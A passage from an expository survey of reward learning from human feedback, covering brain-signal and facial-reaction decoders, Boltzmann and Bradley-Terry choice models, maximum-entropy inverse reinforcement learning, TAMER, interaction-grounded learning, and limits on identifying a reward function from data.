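A more basic problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm while it learned. Both studies replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, and neither paper gives the rule for matching recordings to simulated actions. Kim and colleagues present their method as a way to learn unspoken preferences, such as how much clearance people like around obstacles. But the recordings could not contain preferences about the simulated obstacles, because the 12 people had never seen those obstacles.

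### Blood flow and the Tufts dataset

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but the blood response lags by 5 to 7 seconds. A robot that acts every 1.5 seconds would take three or four more actions in that time.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded fNIRS signals from 25 participants at Tufts University. The dataset is the first step towards NEURO-LOOP, their proposed system for training agents from these signals. It covers three tasks: a robot arm that places a block, a spacecraft that must land between flags, and the game Flappy Bird. Participants watched an agent in some sessions and controlled it themselves in others. The agents they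 watched started with a near-optimal policy and switched to a worse one at a random moment. In the robot task, "suboptimal" behaviour was a smooth movement to the wrong place, while "worst-case" behaviour included jerky movements and dropping the block.

The decoders received summary statistics of the signal, such as its mean and slope, over windows of about 5 to 7 seconds. Santaniello and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100% that is high only when a decoder finds most true cases of a class and raises few false alarms. F1 averaged 67% for two classes (optimal or not) and 46% for three, where chance would give 50% and 33%.

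Those averages come from decoders trained on other recordings of the same people. With a new person, the scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54 for two classes and between 0.26 and 0.33 for three, which is roughly chance. Calibration on about a fifth of the new person's data brought reported relative gains of 17% and 41%, but the scores still reached only 0.52–0.57 and 0.35–0.51. Each new user would therefore need a calibration session, and the two-class signal would still be only slightly better than chance.

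Even the scores for familiar people may be too high. The windows started only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. The paper does not state whether neighbouring windows could be divided between the training and test sets. If they could, a decoder could score well partly because it was tested on much of the same data it was trained on. Models that predicted the size of the agent's error on a continuous scale showed a similar gap between familiar and new participants. They explained about 80% of the variation for familiar participants but could not generalise to new ones.

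### Adding the signal to values or to rewards

In a follow-up, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. They worked offline: the training data consisted of stored robot actions, each paired with the brain signal recorded at the time. The arm's learning algorithm estimates Q-values, the long-term values of actions, and replays past experience in order of priority. The researchers tried adding the decoder's output to the reward, to the Q-values, to the replay priorities and to all three. The adjusted quantity was

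n = β(x + cμ),

where *x* is the original quantity, μ is its expected value for the class that the decoder reports, *c* is the decoder's confidence and β is a scaling factor.

Adding the signal to the Q-values worked best, whether alone or combined with using it to change the replay priorities and the reward. Changing the replay priorities helped modestly, and changing the reward made little or no difference compared with using the same stored data without the brain signal. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the advantage of the Q-value method shrank, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the decoded information rather than another feature of the method. The signal helped only when it was introduced early in training, before the arm had learned much.

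Santaniello and colleagues think that the Q-values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. Another explanation is that the decoder's output is closer to a value than to a reward, since the decoder learned to recognise whether an action was near-optimal, which depends on the action's long-term prospects. Knox and Stone argued the same about a trainer's button presses.

The arm also received the task's ordinary reward throughout these experiments, so the improvement was in how quickly it learned a goal the designers could already write down. The decoders were also trained on data from the same pool of participants, so the study did not test how the method would work for a new user.

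### Facial reactions

Earlier work read people's evaluations from their faces. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. To make the participants care how the taxi did, the experimenters paid them according to its earnings, in poker chips exchangeable for a gift card. They did not ask participants to teach the taxi, and told them only that they were recording reactions for research.

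Facial reactions are hard to match to events. They tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some began early because people can see a crash coming. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Smiles were common but had no strong link to either, although several earlier systems had treated them as praise. Reactions to losing 1 and losing 5 also looked much alike. An agent that cannot tell these apart might hit one parked car, which loses the participant 5, to avoid two roadblocks, which would lose only 2.

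The faces contained some usable information. When six of the researchers tried to rank the three events by watching the participants' faces, only one did clearly better than chance. A trained decoder also beat chance on recordings it had not seen. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a reward function that leads to optimal behaviour.

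Cui and colleagues gave the decoder no information about the taxi's position or actions, so that it might work in other tasks. They adapted it to a robot that sorts cans for recycling and pooled all the participants' reactions. Its ranking of eight robot movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was an easy case, because the observers gave the agent their full attention. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a robot is learning from their faces may start to exaggerate or fake their reactions.

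### Whose judgement the decoder learns

A decoder learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, and in most of these studies the labels did not come from the person. In the Tufts dataset, they depend on when the agent began to fail and how far its actions differed from those of ten near-optimal policies. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) says its framework uses the "intrinsic human reward system", but its labels, too, describe the agent's performance. The EEG studies have a similar problem. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, experimenters had programmed the robot's mistakes in advance. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports that participants in most earlier EEG studies were explicitly shown which action was correct.

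Suppose the delivery robot's user dislikes the shortcut because it crosses a flower bed. If a shortest-path algorithm labels the robot's actions, it marks every trip across the flowers as correct. The user's annoyance then becomes a training example of how a brain responds to a correct action. A decoder that matched these labels perfectly would output approval for trips the user dislikes.

Reported accuracy cannot expose this problem, because researchers calculate it from the same labels. Let *a* be the probability that a decoder reads the person's opinion correctly, and *q* the probability that this opinion agrees with the label. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy for two classes is

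aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With a = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A decoder that reads opinions correctly 70% of the time from people who always agree with the labels would have the same score. If people agree with the labels 90% of the time, a decoder that reads their opinions perfectly scores 0.90, less than the 1.00 scored by a decoder that ignores their opinions and always detects the label.

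A decoder could predict the label without detecting the person's opinion, because good and bad performance differ in other ways. A jerky robot arm looks different from a smooth one and may draw more attention. Researchers also use fNIRS to measure mental workload, which may rise when a task goes badly. Workload is a particular concern in the sessions where participants controlled the agent, because those labels described their own play and a decoder might have learned to recognise when the game was difficult.

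In their 2026 paper, Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not reflect what the participant thought, and call for labels that capture preferences more directly. Assuming that the two match is reasonable for the tasks they used, since almost everyone would rather see a spacecraft land than crash. A decoder trained on such clear cases might also work where nobody can write down the right answer, which is the idea behind EMPATHIC. To test this, researchers would need tasks in which participants want something other than the behavior labelled optimal. Cui and colleagues avoided such disagreement by paying people to share the taxi's goal.

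Some gesture experiments in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues come closer to such a test. A robot had to learn from error-related potentials which action a person meant by each gesture, with no meanings fixed in advance. An action was wrong only if the person had not intended it, and the decoders detected errors with about 87% accuracy. This is encouraging for simple instructions, but recognising a misunderstood gesture is easier than measuring how much someone prefers one acceptable route to another.

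Researchers could also ask participants to rate the agent's behaviour and train the decoder on those ratings. The labels would then reflect the participants' own judgement, and the decoder could spare them from giving many more ratings. But the decoder would also learn any mistakes in the ratings, and an engineer would still need a model of how ratings relate to the underlying reward.

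## Inferring a reward function from choices, demonstrations and ratings

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one human model for ratings, demonstrations and even a press of the off switch. It treats each as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to pick one with a high underlying reward. To use this model, an engineer has to specify the options and a *grounding*, a rule that links each option to something the robot could do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score a route but not a sentence or a button press.

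### Boltzmann choice

People do not always pick the best option, so the model makes better options more likely without making them certain. In *Boltzmann choice*, the probability of choosing option *c* is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the return of the behaviour that *c* stands for and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best one.

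Suppose the robot watches its user carry parcels. The shortcut, the long way and staying home have returns of 9, 8 and 0. With β = 1, the three terms are e⁹ ≈ 8,103, e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11,085. The user therefore takes the shortcut 73% of the time, takes the long way 27% of the time and stays home about once in 11,000 choices. With β = 0 the user would be equally likely to choose each option, and with β = 3 they would take the shortcut 95% of the time.

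The robot can also run the calculation backwards. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum, which leaves

r(shortcut) − r(long way) = (1/β) ln(P(shortcut) / P(long way)).

If the user takes the shortcut on 73 trips out of 100 and the long way on 27, the estimated difference is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true value of 1. But an engineer who assumed β = 0.5 would get a difference of 1.99 from the same trips. The robot would also learn little about staying home. If the returns were 5, 4 and 0 instead, the user would still have a 61% chance of never staying home in 100 choices.

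A robot can learn from a single trip if it starts with some hypotheses. Suppose the shortcut crosses a flower bed, and the robot assigns a 50% probability to the user minding this, which would lower the shortcut's return to 6. A user who minds takes the shortcut 12% of the time, and one who doesn't takes it 73% of the time. After seeing the user take the shortcut once, the robot should be 86% confident that the user does not mind.

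Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that an observer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best option. Boltzmann choice has the highest entropy of all probability distributions with that average shortfall, so it assumes nothing else about the person. In the delivery example, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27.

Economists reach the same formula from a different assumption. In their model, people always choose what is best for them at the time, but their reward includes a random part that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching assumptions about scale, this model and the maximum-entropy one predict identical behaviour. The robot therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies whether the user took the long way by mistake or because the weather was nice. The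 difference matters if the robot should avoid the user's mistakes but respect their moods. Psychologists also have evidence that people systematically depart from the formula.

### What each kind of feedback can reveal

| Feedback | Options the learner assumes | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on display | The chosen route |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have taken | The route they took |
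| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here for good, or finishing the planned route |
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" | The robot's route, or the one the person expected |

A choice is informative only about what differs between the options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. A correction that bends the robot's path has the same limit, because the new path still ends at the goal. A demonstration can show both preferences, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

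Switching the robot off can be strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the user does so when the robot reaches the midpoint of the long way. If standing still gives a reward of 0, the user has chosen a return of −1 over a return of 8, which someone with β = 1 and the rewards we have assumed would do about once in 8,100 times. The robot should therefore treat its estimate of the reward as much less reliable, but the shutdown alone doesn't show what the user objected to or what they wanted instead.

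The reward inferred from a demonstration depends heavily on which options the person is assumed to have considered, and nobody observes which ones they did consider. If a user has never heard of a shortcut, they will always take the long way, and a robot that assumes they considered both routes will infer that they dislike the shortcut. Transport researchers face the same problem. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, note that analysts do not know which paths a traveller considered, and that generating a list of likely ones can bias the estimates unless the analyst corrects for how the list was made.

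The same model extends to evidence that people did not intend as feedback. If a path is worn but the lawn beside it is not, people have probably been avoiding the lawn, and a robot should too. A reward function written by an engineer can also count as a choice. The engineer picked it because it worked in the situations they tested, so the robot should treat it as evidence of what the engineer wants in those situations and remain uncertain about new ones.

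A learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under the same reward function, provided that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) tested which kind a robot should request. A simulated robot in a grid world could request demonstrations, comparisons or whichever looked more informative, and Milli measured its regret in four environments it had not trained in. Demonstrations were best at the start but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but could refine the estimate further. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, and the experiment did not count the extra effort of giving a demonstration.

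### Training a reward model on comparisons

Developers of language models mostly use the case with two options. In a version from 1952, the *Bradley-Terry model*, each item *i* has a strength pᵢ and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the standard training method from it. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gives Boltzmann choice with β = 1. If the judge chose response A over response B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

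P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A neural network supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. Training looks for the network that makes the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. The probability of all the answers together is a product, so engineers take its logarithm to get a sum and then change the sign to get something to minimise. For each comparison, the loss is

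L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose a network scores the shortcut one point above the long way. Its loss is 0.31 when the user picks the shortcut and 1.31 when they pick the long way. If the user picks the shortcut in 73 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.99, the same estimate as before. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

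The method therefore infers how strong a preference is from how consistently people express it. A unanimous preference for a route that saves one second produces the same data as a unanimous preference for not being run over. When answers are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two options' rewards grows, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops. Lambert reports that engineers usually train reward models on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting. Some developers have also asked people to rate how much better the chosen response is. Meta used such ratings for Llama 2 to require a larger gap for stronger preferences, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

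### Matching features in demonstrations

With demonstrations, the sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over every possible path. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A path with feature totals *f* has a return of θ·f, where θ is the list of weights, and its probability is

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f).

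Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is the average of their feature totals. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of *f* over all paths, weighted by their probabilities under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f,

or the features of the person's behaviour minus those the model expects. If the person's paths contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

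The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end states to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards to find the expected frequency of visits to each state. They multiply each state's frequency by its features and add up the results to get the expected features.

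In the delivery example, suppose the features are the number of steps and whether the parcel arrives. The user averages 1.27 steps, and the parcel nearly always arrives. With both weights at zero, the model gives each option a probability of 1/3, so it predicts an average of 1 step and 0.67 arrivals. Both are below the user's averages, so both weights rise at first. The weight on steps rises even though the user dislikes walking, because only routes with steps deliver the parcel. Once the arrival weight has made staying home unlikely, the model predicts about 1.5 steps, more than the user takes, and the weight on steps falls. The averages match when the weights reach the user's true rewards, −1 per step and 10 for arrival.

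Bradley-Terry training follows the same rule. If the scores are a weighted sum of features, the gradient for one comparison is the features of the chosen response minus the average features of the two responses, weighted by the model's probability of each being chosen. The only difference is that the average covers two responses instead of all possible paths. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a gradient for nonlinear reward functions, such as neural networks, and recovers feature matching as the special case where the reward is linear.

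Once the learner's feature averages match the person's, its behaviour earns the same expected return under any weights on those features, so it can do as well as the person even if the learned weights are wrong. This guarantee covers only the listed features, so a robot that matches its user's average steps and arrivals may still trample the flower bed if trampling isn't on the list.

Ziebart and colleagues also showed why it matters whether the options are whole routes or single turns. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places. One branches off at the first junction, while the other two share a road before they split. If drivers choose between whole routes, each route gets a third of the traffic. Some earlier methods applied the exponential rule at each junction, using the value of the best continuation, and so predicted 50%, 25% and 25%. Because two thirds of drivers actually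 take the shared road, such a method would wrongly assign a higher reward to the routes that use it.

They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 trips not used for training, its most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The average was 77.3% for the junction-based method and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers always take the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned reward improves predictions, though the gain over the junction-based method is small. It is weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted because, as Tran and colleagues stress, matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences.

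### Ratings as judgements of long-run value

Bradley-Terry training and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both produce a reward function, which another algorithm then uses to find a policy that maximizes reward over time. TAMER skips this long-term optimization because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers long-term effects when giving each rating. Learning is then ordinary regression on the ratings.

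In the delivery example, suppose the user's ratings equal the values of the actions: 9 for the shortcut, 8 for the first step of the long way, 0 for staying home, and 9 for the step from the midpoint to the door. TAMER picks the shortcut. An agent that treated the ratings as rewards and added them up would expect 8 + 9 = 17 from the long way and choose that instead.

TAMER makes the opposite mistake if the user rates only the immediate reward. The first step of the long way then gets −1, so with the shortcut closed, TAMER would stay home. In simulations in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER did badly when its feedback was immediate reward. Q-learning, which adds up future feedback, did well with this and two other kinds of feedback, so adding up ratings is not always harmful. The two readings are ends of a scale, since *Facial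 Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original TAMER as discounting future ratings completely (γ = 0) and a later variant as using γ close to 1.

Knox and Stone also had to handle missing and delayed ratings. Their agent doesn't learn from a missing rating, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. In a fast task, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, it spread the credit for each rating over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. In Tetris, agents taught by nine people cleared an average of about 66 lines by their third game, when the other methods compared cleared 5 or fewer. But the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward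 modeling* (2018) argues more generally that this kind of training limits the agent's ingenuity and leaves the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences.

Reward-rational choice offers another interpretation of the same button. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people rate a robot relative to what they expected from it. Suppose the robot takes the long way, worth 8. With β = 1, a user who expected it to stay home would press "good" more than 99.9% of the time, but one who expected the shortcut would do so only 27% of the time. Knox and Stone similarly suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If they do, an agent that takes ratings at face value would learn that the long way had become worse, when only the user's expectations had changed.

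### Signals whose meaning is not given

All these methods assume that the meaning of a signal is known before learning starts. *Interaction-grounded learning* (IGL) tries to learn that meaning too. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of an owner learning what a new dog likes from its reactions. At each step, the agent sees the situation, takes an action and observes a reaction. It learns a policy together with a *reward decoder*, which estimates from the reaction whether the hidden reward was 0 or 1.

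This assumes that the reaction depends consistently on the hidden reward and that actions chosen at random seldom please the user. Reactions that are rare under random behaviour are then likely to indicate that the user is pleased. Suppose the delivery robot chooses at random among 20 routes, and the user likes only one and hums when pleased. Humming follows about 5% of trips, so the decoder can label it as reward, and the policy can learn which route produces it.

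This reasoning fails badly when very unpleasant events are also rare. If Lassie trembles at the sound of a lawnmower, the decoder may classify the trembling as delight, and the agent will seek out lawnmowers. A later version, IGL-P, has three hidden states instead of two and uses some labelled examples to tell very good from very bad. It also learns which reactions are rare in each context, so it can adapt to users who express themselves differently, such as a cat that wags its tail when annoyed.

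AIhub reports two tests of IGL-P on recommendations. When recommending images to Windows users, IGL-P received as much desirable feedback as Microsoft's existing system and less negative feedback. Engineers had tuned the existing system's reward function by hand over years. On data from Facebook news pages, where groups of readers use emoji reactions differently, IGL-P's recommendations were more consistent across groups than those from Facebook's earlier reward formulas. In both cases, the designers still had to know what some reactions meant, because IGL-P needs labelled examples to distinguish enthusiasm from outrage.

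## What remains undetermined even with perfect data

More data makes the previous section's estimates more precise, but some uncertainty remains no matter how much data is collected. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the simple example of an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B or dislike A, and watching the same trip a million times will not show which. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

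*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when ambiguity in the reward matters. It treats the data source as a function *f* that turns a reward function into data, and the intended use as a function *g* that turns a reward function into a result, such as the best policy. No amount of data can separate R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair.

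### Potential shaping

The best-known source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for a step from *s* to *s′* to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step of a route then adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step comes one period later, so it adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. Later steps cancel in the same way, so after *n* steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The definition requires a potential of 0 at any state where behaviour ends, so a completed route gains −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from that starting point. As Skalse (2025) recounts in a doctoral thesis, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, and that no other way of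 adding to a reward function has this property in every environment.

In the delivery example, the first leg of the long way has a reward of −1 and the second has −1 + 10 = 9. If the midpoint has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, the rewards become −1 + 5 = 4 and 9 − 5 = 4. The long way's return is still 8. The shortcut and staying home don't pass through the midpoint, so their returns remain 9 and 0.

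Suppose building work closes the shortcut and blocks the path beyond the midpoint, so that every trip ends there with the parcel undelivered. Setting out now has a return of −1 under the original, unshaped reward, so the robot should stay home, but it has a return of 4 under the shaped reward, so the robot carries the parcel to the dead end. Nobody could have foreseen this from the user's choices of route, because both reward functions give the three routes returns of 9, 8 and 0, and Boltzmann choice therefore predicts the same behaviour from both.

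The potential adds reward when the robot reaches the midpoint and subtracts it when the robot leaves. The building work has made the midpoint a dead end, so the added reward is never subtracted. The potential must be 0 wherever behaviour ends, but at the midpoint it is 5. Closing only the shortcut would have done no harm, because the long way is worth 8 under both functions.

The regret here is only 1, but the potential could be any size. With a potential of 500, the two legs would have rewards of 499 and −491, which still add up to 8, and the robot would set out for the dead end even if the penalty for getting there had become very large.

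Changing the discount factor also stops the terms from cancelling. If γ = 0.1, the shortcut is closed and the path is clear, then the long way is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the robot should stay home. Under the shaped reward, the same trip is worth 4 + 0.4 = 4.4.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each kind of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct human model. Besides shaping, these changes often include *redistribution*. Suppose a step is equally likely to end on the path or on the lawn. Adding 3 to the reward for ending on the path and subtracting 3 from the reward for ending on the lawn leaves the step's average reward unchanged, so it does not affect what anyone should do.

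| What the learner observes | What it cannot determine | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The policy of someone who follows a Boltzmann-type model | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole routes | Shaping with equal potential at all starting points; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
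| Noisy comparisons of route fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole routes | At least shaping (as for noisy comparisons), rescaling and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |

"Noisy" here means that the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. The table implies that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. A perfect judge picks the shortcut over the long way every time, which reveals only the order. A judge who picks it 73% of the time also reveals that the gap between their returns is 1. The earlier reward function with an extra penalty of 7 at the midpoint, under which the routes return 9, 1 and 0, fits every error-free comparison of two routes. But if a gate on the shortcut is locked half the time, leaving the robot at home, then trying the shortcut is equivalent to the coin toss described earlier.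 A robot trained on this reward would try the gate when the user would prefer the long way, with a regret of 8 − 4.5 = 3.5.

Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity of shaping, because a fragment can stop at the midpoint. If users compare the first leg alone with staying put, one with the underlying reward usually prefers staying put (0 against −1), while one with the shaped reward nearly always prefers the leg (4 against 0). The short video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors are fragments, so in principle they carry more information than whole episodes would. Fragments remove the ambiguity only if people judge a clip by the reward inside it. If people credit a robot that sets out with the delivery to come, their answers will follow long-run value, and the ambiguity will return.

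Most of these gaps are harmless while the robot stays in the environment where the data came from. Moving it to another environment can be much worse than the dead end suggests. Skalse and colleagues prove this for data that leave redistribution open and actions whose consequences differ between the old and new environments. Whatever expected rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function compatible with the data produces them.

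Suppose the last step to the door has always succeeded. The data then don't constrain the reward for slipping into the pond, so the learned function could set it at −50 or at +1,000. If the path freezes and the robot slips half the time, +1,000 would make the icy path very attractive. The theorem shows that such functions are among the candidates, but a learning method's biases determine which one it picks. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends. A reward function that depends only on the state and the action rules out this redistribution, but it cannot distinguish a step that ends in the pond from one that ends at the door.

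Combining two kinds of data narrows the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other does not. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

### Watching the person in more than one environment

A person's choices mix what a step is worth in itself with the value of where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much this hides when the person follows an entropy-regularised policy, which is Boltzmann choice applied to long-run values. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and one number per state is missing. Cao and colleagues prove that the missing numbers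 can be anything. For every function *v* of the state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has *v* as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state and λ sets how random the choices are (it corresponds to 1/β).

Setting *v* to 0 everywhere leaves only the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities. In the delivery example, the rewards are then −0.31 for the shortcut, −1.31 for setting out on the long way, −9.31 for staying home and 0 for the last leg. None of these numbers resembles the underlying reward, but the gaps between the routes are still 1 and 8. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this substitute gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided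 the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same.

An engineer who needs a single reward function has to add an assumption. A common one in economics is to fix the reward of one reference action in each state, such as at 0. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this picks out exactly one function, but the choice matters once the environment changes. If the reference actions are staying home at the base and walking on at the midpoint, the first leg has a reward of 8 and the second has 0, so the robot would have an even stronger incentive to visit the dead end. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that vary over time, and choose the function that switches least often or uses the fewest features. This choice is reasonable if the person's reward is that simple.

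A second environment can supply evidence in place of an assumption. Let the two legs of the long way have unknown rewards *x* and *y*. The robot learns that x + y = 8 from how often a user who doesn't discount takes the long way instead of staying home. If it also sees the user choose while discounting with γ = 0.5, it learns that x + 0.5y = 3.5. Subtracting gives y = 9 and therefore x = −1, which rules out the shaped alternative. Watching the user at the dead end would also have been informative, because with β = 1 they would set out 27% of the time under the underlying reward and 98% of the time under the shaped one.

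Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments with the same states, actions and reward function. Let γ̃ and T̃ be the discount factor and transition probabilities of the second environment. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *w̃* is constant. Roughly, no meaningful shaping in one environment can pass for shaping in the other. At most one reward function then fits the person's behaviour in both environments, apart from an added constant. The equation has to hold for every combination of state and action, which usually makes it hard to satisfy if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

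The constant is harmless in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues study, but it can matter if the robot later does a task in which trips end at different times. For example, adding 2 to every step would make the long way worth 12 and the shortcut 11.

Meeting the condition also does not guarantee a usable estimate. Suppose the two discount factors are 1 and 0.99, and the correct measurements are x + y = 8 and x + 0.99y = 7.91. If the second were mismeasured as 7.96, the robot would conclude that each leg is worth 4, which is the shaped reward again. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the environments must differ enough for the equations to be stable.

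A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. A user with time for only one more step has no reason to set out for the midpoint, so their choice reveals the reward of the first leg alone. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant, under three conditions. The learner must know the reward for each final state, the person must be able to reach every state by some common time, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

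Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that chooses the environments. If its choice is unrestricted, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results to continuous states and actions. In practice, the hardest requirements to meet are probably that the learner already knows how the person discounts future rewards and that the person's reward stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions.

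### Reward or irrationality?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know the human model either. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and the *planner* *p* is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person if *p*(*R*) is the person's policy.

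Suppose the user always takes the shortcut. They may want quick deliveries and plan well. They may instead hate deliveries, valuing the shortcut at −9, the other route at −8 and staying home at 0, and reliably choose the worst option. Or they may care about nothing and take the shortcut out of habit. All three combinations of reward and way of choosing predict the same behaviour. A robot that acted on the second explanation would stay home, with a regret of 9 if the first were true.

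Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one remains however many environments the robot observes, because reversing both the person's planner and their reward leaves their behaviour the same in every environment.

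Armstrong also describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. The outsider may have coerced the agent, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys. A complete description of the agent's behaviour fits all three accounts.

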